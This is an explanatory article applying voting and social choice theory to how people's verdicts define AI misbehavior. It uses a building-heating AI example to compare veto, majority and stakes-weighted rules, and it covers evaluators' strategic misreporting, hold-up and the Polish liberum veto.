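# Strategic misreporting when evaluators know their verdicts define AI misbehavior

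## What does it mean for people's verdicts to define AI misbehavior?

Strategic misreporting means telling a decision-maker something one does not believe in order to change the decision. Economists and voting theorists have long studied it in elections, auctions and committees. It also arises in artificial intelligence (AI) wherever people's opinions determine whether a system behaved badly. A *verdict* is a report by a resident, customer or paid rater that some action of the AI was bad or acceptable, sometimes with a grade or a statement of how much was at stake. If these *evaluators* know that their verdicts are decisive, some of them can gain by misreporting.

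One definition of AI alignment rests directly on people's judgments. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger calls an agent *impact aligned* with humans if it takes no action that we would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. Hubinger builds other definitions on this one, so any unclarity in "we would judge" carries over to them. For example, an agent is *intent aligned* if the best possible policy for the objective it appears to pursue would be impact aligned.

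Hubinger's definition depends on what "we" would judge to be bad, but "we" are many people, and we disagree. If three people in a building think an action was bad and six think it was fine, the definition doesn't settle whether "we" judged it bad, so anyone who applies it has to choose a rule for combining verdicts. They also have to rely on what people report, because nobody can observe a judgment directly. One could read "would judge" as an idealized judgment, the one people would reach with full information and nothing to gain. Under that reading, lies wouldn't change what counts as misbehavior, but they could still distort how the definition is applied, because the only way to learn the idealized judgment is through real people's reports.

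In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) raise the same questions about AI training: which people judge, how their judgments are combined, and how the judgments they express relate to their actual preferences. They want AI developers to draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into collective decisions.

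### Verdicts as evidence and verdicts as authority

How much a false verdict matters depends on what the verdict is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people whose ratings developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model toward outputs people rate highly. In the role Coyne calls *extension*, annotators try to answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule any answer they dislike. The other two roles give annotators some independence.

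Under the *evidence* model, a verdict is evidence of a fact that holds whether or not the annotator reports it. This may be a plain fact, such as whether a model's advice on a drug dose is correct, or a fact about a community, such as whether its members find a phrase offensive. Under the *authority* model, the annotators' verdicts settle the question. They count because the annotators are a representative sample of the public, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature".

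When verdicts are evidence about a fact, a developer can in principle check them by looking up the fact or by seeing whether annotators agree, since agreement suggests that they are converging on something real. Coyne argues that under the authority model, neither agreement scores nor answer keys written by the designers make sense, because the annotators may be "defining a new standard altogether".

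Misreporting is hard to identify when verdicts define misbehavior. Suppose an action is bad exactly when the combined verdict is "bad", and an auditor suspects that one objection was a lie. The auditor can't compare the objection with the truth about the action, because there is no such truth until the verdicts are in. Comparing it with the combined verdict is circular, since the objection helped produce that verdict. Even if enough people lie to change the result, the result is still correct under the definition. A false verdict contradicts only the evaluator's own opinion, which nobody else has access to.

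Few real arrangements are this pure. Coyne does not think a lone annotator has any authority, and holds that even a representative group must stay within reasonable views of what "harmful" means. A verdict can also be evidence and have authority at the same time. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts bind us partly because they track the truth and partly because of how courts select jurors. Parts of a verdict can often be checked, too. If a resident reports that a bedroom fell to 12 degrees, a thermometer reading can show that the report is false, even if the residents decide whether 12 degrees makes the AI's action bad.

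### Three rules, nine residents

Suppose an AI runs a building's heating and lowers it at night, and nine residents judge the action. Each resident has a stake, which measures on a common scale how much the night temperature affects them. Three think the action was bad, and their stakes are 8 each, perhaps because they are ill or have a newborn. The other six think it was acceptable, and their stakes are 2 each. Everyone reports honestly.

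Under the *veto rule*, the action counts as bad if at least one evaluator objects. Under the *majority rule*, it counts as bad if more than half object. Under the *stakes-weighted rule*, it counts as bad if the stakes of those who object add up to more than the stakes of those who approve. In symbols, with *s* for an evaluator's stake, the last condition is

Σ *s* (objectors) > Σ *s* (approvers).

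| Rule | Test | Honest count | Collective verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | at least 1 objection | 3 objections | bad |
| Majority | more than half object | 3 of 9 | acceptable |
| Stakes-weighted | objectors' stakes exceed approvers' | 24 against 12 | bad |

So even when everyone reports honestly, whether the AI misbehaved depends on the rule. The veto and majority rules are both *quota rules*, under which an action counts as bad if at least a fixed number of evaluators object. The veto rule has a quota of one, and with nine residents, the majority rule has a quota of five.

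Each rule has something in its favor. A veto protects a person whom an action would badly hurt and everyone else would outvote. Majority rule is, as Coyne notes, the default way of settling disagreements, and many people think it gives even the losers a reason to comply, especially if they can expect to win on other issues. In favor of weighing stakes, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. They object that simple majority rule lets people with little at stake impose a large loss on a minority, which closely fits the heating case. If the stakes measure real gains and losses, the three objectors lose 24 from the cold night and the six approvers gain at most 12, so a rule that picks the larger sum picks the better outcome overall.

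That "if" is important. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define a stake as the difference a decision makes to someone's interests, and they say strong feelings alone should not earn a person extra power. They also have in mind cases where others already know roughly how large each person's stake is, so the vote only has to reveal which side the person is on. In the heating case, the residents state their own stakes, which makes the rule easier to run but gives them one more thing to misreport.

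In voting theory, "veto" also names a different rule, one for choosing among several options. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes a rule in which each voter gives a point to every option except the one they rank last, and the option with the most points wins. The winner is therefore the option that the fewest voters rank last. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) uses "Veto" in the same sense.

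A single mark doesn't block an option under that rule. If nine residents each marked the worst of three night temperatures and the marks fell four, three and two, the temperature with two marks would win. With only two options, the scoring rule is the same as majority voting, because marking one option as worst amounts to voting for the other. In the heating case, it would give "acceptable" by six points to three, whereas the veto rule defined above gives "bad".

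### Judging an action bad and wanting it condemned

Someone who thinks an action was fine may not want the group to say so. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List complain that the literature on group judgments is often unclear on this point. Their example is an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions lead to global warming. If taxes on emissions go up exactly when the group endorses that belief, the owner has a reason to want the group to reject it.

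Suppose one of the six approving residents works for a firm that sells a rival heating controller. This resident slept well and thinks the AI acted sensibly, so their *honest judgment* is "acceptable". But they want the outcome to be "bad", because the building might then change suppliers. The reverse can also happen, when someone thinks the action was wrong but dreads the consequences of a "bad" verdict.

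Dietrich and List say it is an empirical question whether people in a given group want the verdict they believe is right. People who only want the group to get the answer right do, and some rules provably give them no reason to lie. That guarantee doesn't cover the rival's employee, who has other aims.

I think whether a self-interested verdict is a lie depends on what the organizers ask. Someone might object that it isn't a lie, because people with authority over a question are entitled to answer it as they please.

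The employee's "yes" is false if the form reads "Was this action bad?", but their "no" may be sincere if it reads "Should the AI be allowed to do this?" Coyne finds that many instructions to annotators don't make clear which kind of question they are answering, and suspects that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

When some people vote for what benefits them and others for what they think is right, the total can be worthless as a guide to either. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells an example by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. Option A is in the interests of 40% of voters, and option B is in the interests of the other 60%. In both groups, 80% believe that B serves the common good. If the first group votes for its interests and the second for what it believes is the common good, A gets all of the 40% and a fifth of the 60%, and wins with 52%. Yet A benefits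 only a minority, and only 20% of voters believe it is right. This split of motives is unlikely, but nobody in the example lies, and nobody who saw only the total could tell what had gone wrong.

### Four kinds of misreport

A *misreport* is a verdict that differs from the evaluator's honest judgment and is meant to change an outcome. Honest mistakes and careless clicks do not count.

The rival's employee makes a *false objection* by reporting the night's heating as bad while privately judging it acceptable. People can also have noncommercial motives for false objections. A resident who privately thinks the AI struck a fair balance, but who likes a warm bedroom, also has a reason to report the heating as bad.

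An *exaggerated objection* is a report of more harm, or higher stakes, than the evaluator believes there are. Evaluators usually exaggerate here because they fear that the true figure will have too little influence. Konstantakopoulos, Hamilton and colleagues (2020), in *smartSDH*, describe this temptation in a setting much like the heated building. Two people share an office, and a system sets the lights to the average of their requests. One asks for 100% brightness. The other wants 75%, and so asks for 50% to bring the average to 75%. The researchers then ran a five-month experiment in an office of 27 employees, with payments that in theory made honest requests the best policy. Participants grew less satisfied with both the lighting and the payments over time, so the theory did not reliably predict how much people would like the system.

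*Feigned approval* is the reverse of a false objection, with the evaluator reporting an action as acceptable while judging it bad. This makes sense for someone who minds the consequences of a "bad" verdict more than the action. For example, a resident who thought the cold night was wrong might still approve it if a "bad" verdict would lead the landlord to switch the AI off, raising everyone's bills.

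A *complaint campaign* consists of objections that a group coordinates, or that a few people file repeatedly, to move the collective verdict. Three objectors who are too few to win under majority rule can recruit two neighbors, or file under extra names if nobody checks. Conitzer and colleagues note that participation through several accounts is a real concern for votes over the internet but not for a show of hands in a meeting. Campaigns fit the definition of a misreport less neatly than the other three kinds, since every member may sincerely object, but repeat filing does give a false impression of how many people object.

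### Do people act on what they know?

Dietrich and List distinguish the *opportunity* to manipulate a verdict, which depends only on the rule, from the *incentive* to do so, which also depends on what the evaluator wants. Neither matters much if evaluators ignore how others will use their answers.

Experiments suggest that some people do adjust their responses to influence the AI that will learn from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. Across five studies, people changed their behavior to instill the routines they wanted in an AI, though this falls short of lying about a judgment.

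The effect seems to require attention. In a follow-up study, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some participants could read how their choices would train an AI for future players. Most agreed to the training, and most skipped the explanation. Those who skipped it behaved much like people who didn't know about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Participants chose whether to read it, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who reads such notices. Either way, a pool of evaluators is likely to contain a few who have studied how their verdicts count and many who have not, and the first group is better placed to exploit the rule.

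## When does a yes-or-no verdict give nobody a reason to lie?

Knowing how verdicts count helps an evaluator only if the rule sometimes rewards a false report. Almost every rule for choosing among three or more outcomes sometimes does. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh give an example that can be adapted to the heated building. Suppose three residents choose a night temperature of 16, 18 or 20 degrees. Each names one temperature, the one with the most votes wins, and ties go to the lowest. The first resident names 16 and the second names 18. The third likes 20 best, then 18, then 16. If the third resident votes honestly for 20, there is a three-way tie and the building gets 16 degrees, which that resident likes least. If the third resident votes for 18 instead, 18 wins.

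The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out a general way to remove the incentive to lie. It applies to rules that always pick exactly one winner without using chance, whatever preferences people have. If such a rule can produce three or more outcomes, then either one fixed person always gets their favorite of those outcomes, or in some situation somebody can gain by misreporting.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the theorem independently in the 1970s. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), Gibbard derived it from a broader result about any procedure, with or without ballots, in which people's actions jointly determine an outcome. Only trivial procedures guarantee that each participant, whatever they want, has one course of action that is best regardless of what the others do. So replacing votes with points, grades or written complaints doesn't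 solve the problem by itself.

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two outcomes, because there is no compromise to vote for. The third resident gained by giving up on 20 degrees, which could not win, to get 18 rather than 16. When the only possible verdicts are "bad" and "acceptable", someone who wants "bad" can misreport only by voting for "acceptable", the outcome they like less.

The two-outcome case remains special even when a rule uses chance. Conitzer and Walsh describe a later theorem of Gibbard's, from 1977, which shows that every strategyproof rule of this kind amounts to a lottery over simpler rules. In each simpler rule, either at most one person's vote matters or at most two outcomes can win. For example, a rule could draw two of the three temperatures at random and hold a majority vote between them.

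Only the number of outcomes the rule can produce matters, and it may be smaller than the number that exist. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*, note that a designer may choose to limit a rule to two outcomes. The building's residents could be asked to decide only whether the AI's action was bad, even if there were ten possible responses to a cold night.

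### Why honesty is the best policy under a quota rule

Having only two outcomes makes a strategyproof rule possible but doesn't guarantee one. Quota rules do qualify, and the proof is short. Let *q* be the quota, the number of objections that makes an action bad. Take one evaluator who wants the collective verdict to match their own honest judgment, and let *m* be the number of *other* evaluators who object. There are three possibilities:

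- If *m* ≥ *q*, the verdict is "bad" whatever this evaluator reports.
- If *m* ≤ *q* − 2, the verdict is "acceptable" whatever they report, because one more objection would still leave the total short of the quota.
- If *m* = *q* − 1, the evaluator is pivotal. The verdict is "bad" if they object and "acceptable" if they don't.

A lie changes the verdict only if the evaluator is pivotal, and then it produces the verdict they didn't want. They can therefore lose by lying but never gain, and they don't need to know *m* to see this. This holds for any quota, so for one isolated verdict, the veto rule (*q* = 1) and the majority rule (*q* = 5 with nine residents) are both strategyproof.

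In the heating case, where three residents object and six approve, nobody is pivotal under either rule. A resident is pivotal under a veto only if nobody else objects, and under majority rule only if exactly four others object. Here, each objector has two fellow objectors, and each approver faces three objections. If one approver became an objector, the five remaining approvers would all be pivotal under majority rule.

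The proof requires *monotonicity*, which means that an extra objection can never turn a verdict of "bad" into "acceptable". Sensible-looking rules can lack this property. Suppose a building's rule, designed to guard against complaint campaigns, counts an action as bad if five, six or seven residents object, but throws out the objections as a suspected campaign if eight or nine do. A resident who thinks the action was bad, and who knows that seven others have objected, should approve it, because an eighth objection would change the verdict to "acceptable".

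Dietrich and List proved a general version for groups that judge any number of questions. They showed that a rule offers no opportunity for manipulation exactly when it is monotonic and the verdict on each question depends only on the reports about that question. Botan, Novaro and Endriss (2016), in *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*, explain that these two properties are enough because an evaluator can consider one question at a time, and supporting the answer they want never hurts its chances.

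*Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice* (Basile, Rao and Rao, 2020) restates the known result that when nobody is indifferent between two outcomes, the strategyproof rules that give everyone equal power are exactly the quota rules. With *n* people there are *n* + 2 of them, including two that ignore the votes and always give the same answer. Nine residents therefore have eleven possible rules, nine of which depend on what people report. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* adds that with an odd number of voters, only majority rule also treats the two outcomes alike. A veto rule treats people equally but makes "bad" much easier to reach than "acceptable".

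More rules give nobody a reason to lie if some people may have more power than others. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022) extends a theorem by Larsson and Svensson about this wider family. Each rule in the family is a list of groups that can secure a given outcome, and any larger group that contains a listed group is also on the list. For example, an action might count as bad if the resident with a newborn objects or if any four others do. Botan and colleagues counted 256 ways to turn three people's yes-or-no reports into one verdict, of which only 20 are monotonic. Those 20 include six weighted rules, in which one person's report counts double.

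The stakes-weighted rule also belongs to this family, as long as someone other than the evaluators sets the stakes in advance. An extra objection then only adds weight in favor of a "bad" verdict.

Strategyproof rules also have practical benefits. Conitzer and Walsh list several problems with rules that reward lying: well-informed voters gain influence while everyone else loses it, people waste effort working out how to vote, and the count no longer reflects what people think. Under a quota rule, a sincere evaluator who never reads the counting instructions does as well as one who has studied them.

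The guarantee also covers some groups. Barberà and colleagues show that with two outcomes, if no individual can gain by lying, no group can lie in a way that benefits every member. Every member of such a group would have to want the same verdict, and their honest reports already support it. But the guarantee fails if some members don't care about the verdict. A resident who was away that night and has no opinion can object as a favor to a neighbor, who may gain while the resident loses nothing.

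### What the proof takes for granted

The proof needs six conditions. There are two possible outcomes, the evaluators judge one action on its own, they don't report how strongly they feel, and each evaluator files one report. No evaluator learns anything about the action from how the others vote, and each wants the group to reach the verdict they believe is right.

Adding a third outcome brings back the temptation to compromise. Suppose the residents can judge an action "bad", "excusable" or "acceptable", and the verdict with the most votes wins. Someone who thinks the action was bad but expects few others to agree may vote "excusable" to keep "acceptable" from winning.

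Adding a "no opinion" box still leaves only two possible verdicts, but the rule has to be chosen more carefully. Suppose an action counts as bad if objections outnumber approvals and at least five residents give an opinion. Three have objected and one has approved. If a fifth resident honestly approves, the vote is valid and the action counts as bad, three to two. If that resident ticks "no opinion" instead, the vote is invalid and the AI is cleared.

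Basile and colleagues found all the rules that treat everyone alike and give nobody a reason to lie. Each rule applies a series of quotas, moving to the next when too many people are undecided for either side to reach the number it needs. In one example, eleven people decide whether to change the status quo. The change goes through if at least five want it, or if two to four want it and fewer than seven oppose it. For nine people, there are 1,024 such rules.

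When evaluators judge several actions and care how the verdicts combine, lying about one action can help an evaluator get a combination they prefer. In *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, Yoshimura (2026) calculates how many other people's reports someone must know before a lie might help them and cannot hurt them. With nine evaluators, the minimum is one report under a veto and five under majority rule, so the two rules do not protect equally well against such lies when the verdicts are connected.

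An objector can also give an honest yes-or-no verdict but exaggerate its strength if the form asks how much is at stake, for example by writing 8 when the true figure is 2.

Under majority rule, people can gain by filing more than once. The three residents who object to the cold night lose six to three, but if they register four invented neighbors who also object, they win seven to six. Under a veto, the extra names would change nothing, because one objection is enough.

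Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, show why so few rules resist duplicate votes. They consider rules under which nobody gains by voting twice and nobody loses by turning up to vote. If an exact copy of one voter joins the electorate, the new result can't be better by their shared preferences, because the original voter would then gain by voting twice, and it can't be worse, because the copy would then lose by voting. So the result must stay the same.

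The verdict can therefore depend only on whether each side has anyone on it, not on how many people it has. For a single yes-or-no verdict, only two such rules follow the group whenever it is unanimous: one condemns the action if anybody objects, and the other condemns it only if everybody does. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a matching theorem by Fioravanti and Massó (2024) for groups that decide several yes-or-no questions. Under this theorem, a rule that is strategyproof, resists duplicate votes and leaves every combination of answers possible must require either a single vote or a unanimous vote for each "yes".

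The proof also assumes that evaluators would stick to their judgments if they knew how everyone else had voted. Under a veto, an objection changes the verdict only when the other eight residents all approve, and a resident who trusts their neighbors might take those eight approvals as a sign that their own objection is mistaken.

The remaining condition is about motives. The rival heating firm's employee does not meet it, because they want a "bad" verdict on an action they think acceptable. A false objection does the employee no harm if other people's reports have already settled the verdict, and it gets them the verdict they want if their own report decides it. Objecting is therefore their best policy however the others vote, for the same reason that honesty is best for a sincere evaluator.

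A voting theorist might not call this a failure of the rule, because in voting theory an honest ballot states the outcome the voter prefers, and the employee's ballot does that. Strategyproofness therefore does not stop someone from voting for a verdict they want but do not believe.

### How much damage can one liar do?

The veto and majority rules give the employee the same incentive to lie, but they differ in how often the lie changes the result. Suppose the employee objects to everything the AI does, and each of the other eight residents independently objects with probability *p*. The employee decides the verdict when exactly *q* − 1 of the others object. The probability of that is

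C(8, *q* − 1) × *p*^(*q* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *q*),

where C(8, *q* − 1) is the number of ways to choose *q* − 1 people from eight. Under a veto, the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)⁸, the chance that nobody else objects. Under majority rule, it becomes 70 × *p*⁴ × (1 − *p*)⁴, the chance that the others split four to four.

| Objections needed | Chance that the liar is pivotal, *p* = 0.1 | Chance that the liar is pivotal, *p* = 0.5 |
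|---|---|---|
| 1 (veto) | 43% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 15% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 22% |
| 5 (majority) | 0.5% | 27% |

When objections are rare, a veto lets one liar overturn the honest result 43% of the time, about 94 times as often as majority rule does. Requiring two objections barely helps, because an honest resident often supplies the other one, but requiring three helps much more.

When opinion is evenly divided, the order reverses, and the liar decides more than a quarter of the verdicts under majority rule but almost none under a veto. When *p* is about 0.26, the liar decides about 9% of the verdicts under either rule.

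The 0.4% is little reason to favor the veto, though. When each of eight honest residents has an even chance of objecting, at least one objects 99.6% of the time, so the liar is harmless because the rule condemns nearly everything anyway.

Which column matters more depends on what the AI does. A system that regularly has to choose between two evenly matched groups is closer to the second column, while a heating system that usually keeps people comfortable is closer to the first, where a veto is much more vulnerable to a single false objection.

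A single liar is less likely to be pivotal in a larger group under both rules, but the chance falls at different rates. Increasing the group to 51 evaluators cuts the chance under a veto from 43% to about 0.5% when *p* = 0.1, because someone else will almost certainly object. Under majority rule with *p* = 0.5, it cuts the chance only from 27% to about 11%.

These figures assume that people judge independently, which neighbors in the same cold building probably don't. Shared reactions can widen the gap between the rules. If the other eight residents always agreed and objected on one night in ten, the employee's false objection would decide the verdict on nine nights in ten under a veto and never under majority rule.

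## What can a single objector gain under a veto rule?

An evaluator who can settle the verdict alone can also sell their approval. Suppose the building's AI lowers the night temperature from 21 to 15 degrees, which saves the landlord 54 a month, and a "bad" verdict would put it back to 21. Eight residents approve. The ninth sleeps well in the cold but threatens to object unless the landlord takes 20 off the rent. Under a veto rule, the landlord is better off paying the 20 than losing the 54. Economists call this *hold-up*, where someone whose consent is needed uses it to claim a share of what others would gain.

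The proof that honest reporting is best under a quota rule doesn't apply to this resident, because it assumes only two outcomes. The possible rent cut adds a third, an "acceptable" verdict with lower rent, which the resident could get by threatening a false objection.

A landlord who is sure that the resident doesn't mind the cold can ignore the threat, because the resident gains nothing by objecting once the landlord has refused. The threat is more convincing if the residents judge the heating every month, since someone who carries it out once will be believed the next time. It also works if the landlord can't tell a bluffer from a resident who really minds the cold.

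### Concessions and secret ballots

Hold-up depends on the landlord having something to offer in return for approval, because otherwise the resident has no reason to make the threat. Banning rent cuts may not be enough to prevent it, since the landlord could offer a parking space or a quick repair instead.

Secret ballots do less to prevent vote-selling under a veto rule than under majority rule. Under majority rule, the landlord can't check how the resident voted, so approval is hard to sell. Under a veto, the verdict is "acceptable" only if all nine residents approved, so the landlord can promise the rent cut on condition of that verdict. Secrecy hides only who objected when the verdict is "bad". This makes it harder to build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it also protects an objector from neighbors who might pressure them to fake approval.

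If the deal is public, other residents may copy it. If all nine demand 10 each, the landlord would have to pay 90 to save 54, so the cooler nights would end even though nobody minds them.

Under majority rule, the landlord needs only five approvals and can ignore one resident's demand. But majority rule also distorts how much people invest in projects they expect a group to approve. Harstad (2003) finds that they invest too little when approval takes a large majority, because others can withhold approval to demand a share of the gains, and too much when it takes a small one, because they want to join the winning side.

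### Why large groups fail to agree

Hold-up gets worse as the number of people who must consent grows. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what a "yes" is worth to them. They proved that, under mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile project tends to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

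*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) explains the reasoning with a factory that must compensate every resident of a town for its pollution. A resident who overstates the harm gets more money if the factory opens, but makes it less likely to open. In a larger town, one person's claim has less effect on whether the factory opens, while the extra money is as tempting as before. Once the town is large enough, everyone exaggerates, and the factory can't pay them all and still make a profit.

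In the heating case, suppose cooler nights cost each resident 10 a month with probability 30%, independently of the others, and otherwise cost nothing. The landlord saves 6 per resident and the average loss is 3, so cooler nights are nearly always worthwhile, but only the residents know who suffers.

A resident who suffers will not consent unless they expect compensation of at least 10 whenever the cooler nights go ahead. One who doesn't suffer could make the same claim, so honesty has to pay them at least as much. The landlord must therefore expect to pay this much to *every* resident, and can afford it only if

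6 × P(cooler nights) ≥ 10 × P(cooler nights, given that one particular resident claims harm).

So a single claim has to reduce the chance of cooler nights by at least 40%. In a small building, a scheme can achieve this by going ahead only when few people claim harm. With 100 residents, one claim can't make that much difference unless the scheme hardly ever goes ahead. The last column below shows the best any scheme can do if the landlord only needs to break even on average.

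| Residents | Chance that savings cover the losses | Highest possible chance of cooler nights |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 97% | 51% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 22% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.8% |

Banning compensation would remove the reason to lie, but the cooler nights would still usually be vetoed. Every resident who suffered would honestly object, and nine residents would all approve only 4% of the time.

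The result depends on people's losses being independent. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that it can fail when losses have a common cause, because other people's reports then help predict whether a given person is telling the truth. In the paper's simplest model, the best scheme compensates people who claim harm only if everyone claims it. Someone who isn't harmed thinks this very unlikely in a large group, so has little reason to lie. Large groups can then approve projects whenever they are worthwhile, at least if a mediator can cover the occasional large payout. Residents who shared a cold night may well have correlated losses, but a scheme like this would reward them for agreeing to all claim harm.

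Neeman proposes dividing the rights. For example, the landlord could lower the temperature to 18 degrees without consent but would need consent to go further. Residents who want nights warmer than 18 degrees would have to pay for them, which gives them a reason to understate their dislike of the cold and offsets their reason to overstate it when they expect compensation. In some cases, a suitable division makes voluntary agreement efficient. In others, an arbitrator has to impose the decision on people who would rather keep their rights, though Neeman finds that only slight coercion is needed.

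Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem is about whether to permit an action, but a verdict usually concerns something an AI has already done. The two situations are similar if a "bad" verdict stops the AI from repeating the action and the operator can settle objections with refunds or other concessions. With thousands of users, a veto would then block almost any useful behavior that could plausibly harm some of them. If complainants can't get anything in return, the theorem's incentive to exaggerate disappears, but a veto still allows one sincere objection to condemn an action that helps everyone else.

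### The liberum veto

For more than a century, any deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could use the *liberum veto* to end the session and cancel everything it had already agreed. The historian Choińska-Mika describes in *Liberum veto i polski parlamentaryzm* how the deputy Władysław Siciński set the precedent on March 9, 1652, by protesting against an extension of the session and walking out.

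The Sejm had sought unanimity long before that. Zielińska, in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, explains that in the early 16th century, opponents of a measure often fell silent so as not to stand in everyone else's way. Even in the early 17th century, deputies who wanted to break up a session needed many others behind them. Zielińska counts the broken sessions under each king:

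| King | Sessions | Broken up |
|---|---|---|
| Sigismund III (1587–1632) | 37 | 6 |
| Władysław IV (1632–1648) | 15 | 3 |
| John Casimir (1648–1668) | 20 | 7 |
| Michael (1669–1673) | 6 | 4 |
| John III (1674–1696) | 12 | 6 |

The share of broken sessions rose from 17% under the first two kings to 45% under the next three. Under Augustus III (1733–1763), only the session of 1736 passed any laws. *Between Liberty and Crisis* (Perłakowski, 2021) describes 13 others that passed none, though a lone veto wasn't always the cause. In 1746, for example, opponents dragged out the debates and then protested against continuing by candlelight.

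Foreign governments paid for some of this. According to Kosińska's *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej*, Russia spent about 20,000 rubles on bribes in each year that the Sejm met, and also gave away furs and jewels. It kept paid agents among the nobility and sometimes hired deputies to break up a session. Prussia contributed money and helped hide Russia's role. The Russian campaign broke up three sessions in a row between 1719 and 1722, but attempts to break up the sessions of 1718, 1724 and 1726 failed.

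In a hold-up, the objector demands payment for approving, but these deputies were paid to object. Both are possible because one person's vote is decisive. Deputies also used the veto for private ends. Perłakowski reports that Kazimierz Pac broke up the session of 1701–02 after missing out on an appointment, and that the Czartoryski family ended the session of 1754 because they feared it would undo a land deal that benefited them.

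The liberum veto was not the only cause of the paralysis. *Incredible commitment* (2025) attributes it to the rise of a few powerful families who could not credibly commit to agreements, and to a king too weak to settle their disputes. The rule was also much harsher than the veto in the heating case, because one objection undid a whole session's work. An objector can demand more when other decisions depend on the same vote, which is a reason to let evaluators veto an AI's actions only one at a time.

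### The case for a veto

Polish nobles had a serious argument for respecting a lone objection, since the king could bribe a majority with offices. Zielińska explains that after 1652 the nobles accepted that a single objector might be the only deputy the king had failed to corrupt. Kosińska thinks this may have been true only once, in 1773, when Tadeusz Reytan tried to stop the Sejm from approving the partition of the country by its neighbors. Russia, which had posed as the defender of the veto, demanded that the Sejm ignore his protest.

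Under a veto rule, one "bad" verdict is enough to condemn the AI. If there are nine residents, a rival firm that wants the AI condemned has to bribe only one of them, while someone who wants it cleared may have to bribe all nine. Under majority rule, neither needs to bribe more than five. A veto therefore makes more sense when the AI's operator is the one most likely to bribe residents.

A veto also protects people whom a majority would ignore. Suppose cold nights do one sick resident harm worth 30 a month and save each of the other eight 2 on their bills. Under majority rule, the residents clear the AI by eight votes to one, although the sick resident's loss is nearly twice the others' combined gain. Under a veto, the landlord has to turn the heating back up or offer the sick resident enough to make up for the cold. Since the landlord saves 54, a rent cut of 35 would leave both better off.

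That rent cut looks just like the one the bluffer wanted, because in both cases the landlord pays to avoid an objection. The verdicts alone can't show which resident deserves the money, so any veto that gives the sick resident bargaining power also gives it to the bluffer.

Research on voters who each know something different offers another argument against vetoes. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) summarizes this research as finding that large groups make good use of their members' information under majority rule but always make some mistaken decisions under unanimity. But the research assumes a fixed proposal. A landlord who needs nine approvals may propose something milder from the start, such as leaving the sick resident's radiator on. Some laws do require unanimity, such as the US Trust Indenture Act of 1939, which allows outstanding debt to be restructured only if all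 the creditors agree.

### Blocking power in proportion to numbers

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a middle course in 1981, the *proportional veto*, which lets a group rule out a share of the options that roughly matches its share of the voters. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) gives the formula. With *n* voters and *m* options, a group of *k* voters can block

⌈*mk*/*n*⌉ − 1

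options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The group can use this power only against options that all its members rank below the same set of alternatives, and that set must include every option the group lacks the power to block. Moulin proved that at least one option always survives.

Suppose the nine residents choose among ten night temperatures, from 12 to 21 degrees. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) notes that when there is one more option than there are voters, a group of *k* voters can block exactly *k* options. If three residents want the nights as warm as possible, they can rule out 12, 13 and 14 degrees. If the other six want them as cold as possible to save on bills, they can rule out 16 through 21, which leaves 15. A simple majority would have chosen 12, and if each resident could veto any change, the building would have stayed at 21.

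This arrangement limits hold-up but doesn't remove it. Suppose one of the six demands a rent cut and threatens to side with the residents who want warmth. The split would then be four to five, and the temperature would rise to 16. If each degree saves the landlord the same amount, he would stand to lose 9 a month, compared with 54 under an ordinary veto. But all six together could still threaten to push the temperature back to 21 and hold up the landlord for the full 54.

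Residents can also gain by misreporting which temperatures they prefer, even if nobody offers them a concession. *Computing the proportional veto core* shows that a computer can quickly find such a lie for a voter who judges a set of surviving options by its worst member.

Giving minorities much more power than this can result in every option being blocked. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a stronger version in which members of a group can block an option together even if they prefer different alternatives to it. Suppose two residents choose among 16, 18 and 20 degrees. One ranks them in that order, and the other ranks them in reverse. Each blocks the temperature they like least, and together they also block 18, because one prefers 16 to it and the other prefers 20.

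Moulin's rule does not protect a minority when residents give a single yes-or-no verdict. With two options and nine residents, a group of four can't block either option and a group of five can block one, which is majority rule. The proportional veto can help the sick resident only if the building asks people to choose among several things the AI might do, rather than only judge what it did last night.

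## Why would an evaluator approve an action they think was wrong?

Under a veto rule, a single evaluator can condemn an action, yet evaluators sometimes approve actions they think were wrong. Even without a bribe or threat, an evaluator who only wants the correct verdict may reason that if everyone else approves, their own doubt is probably mistaken.

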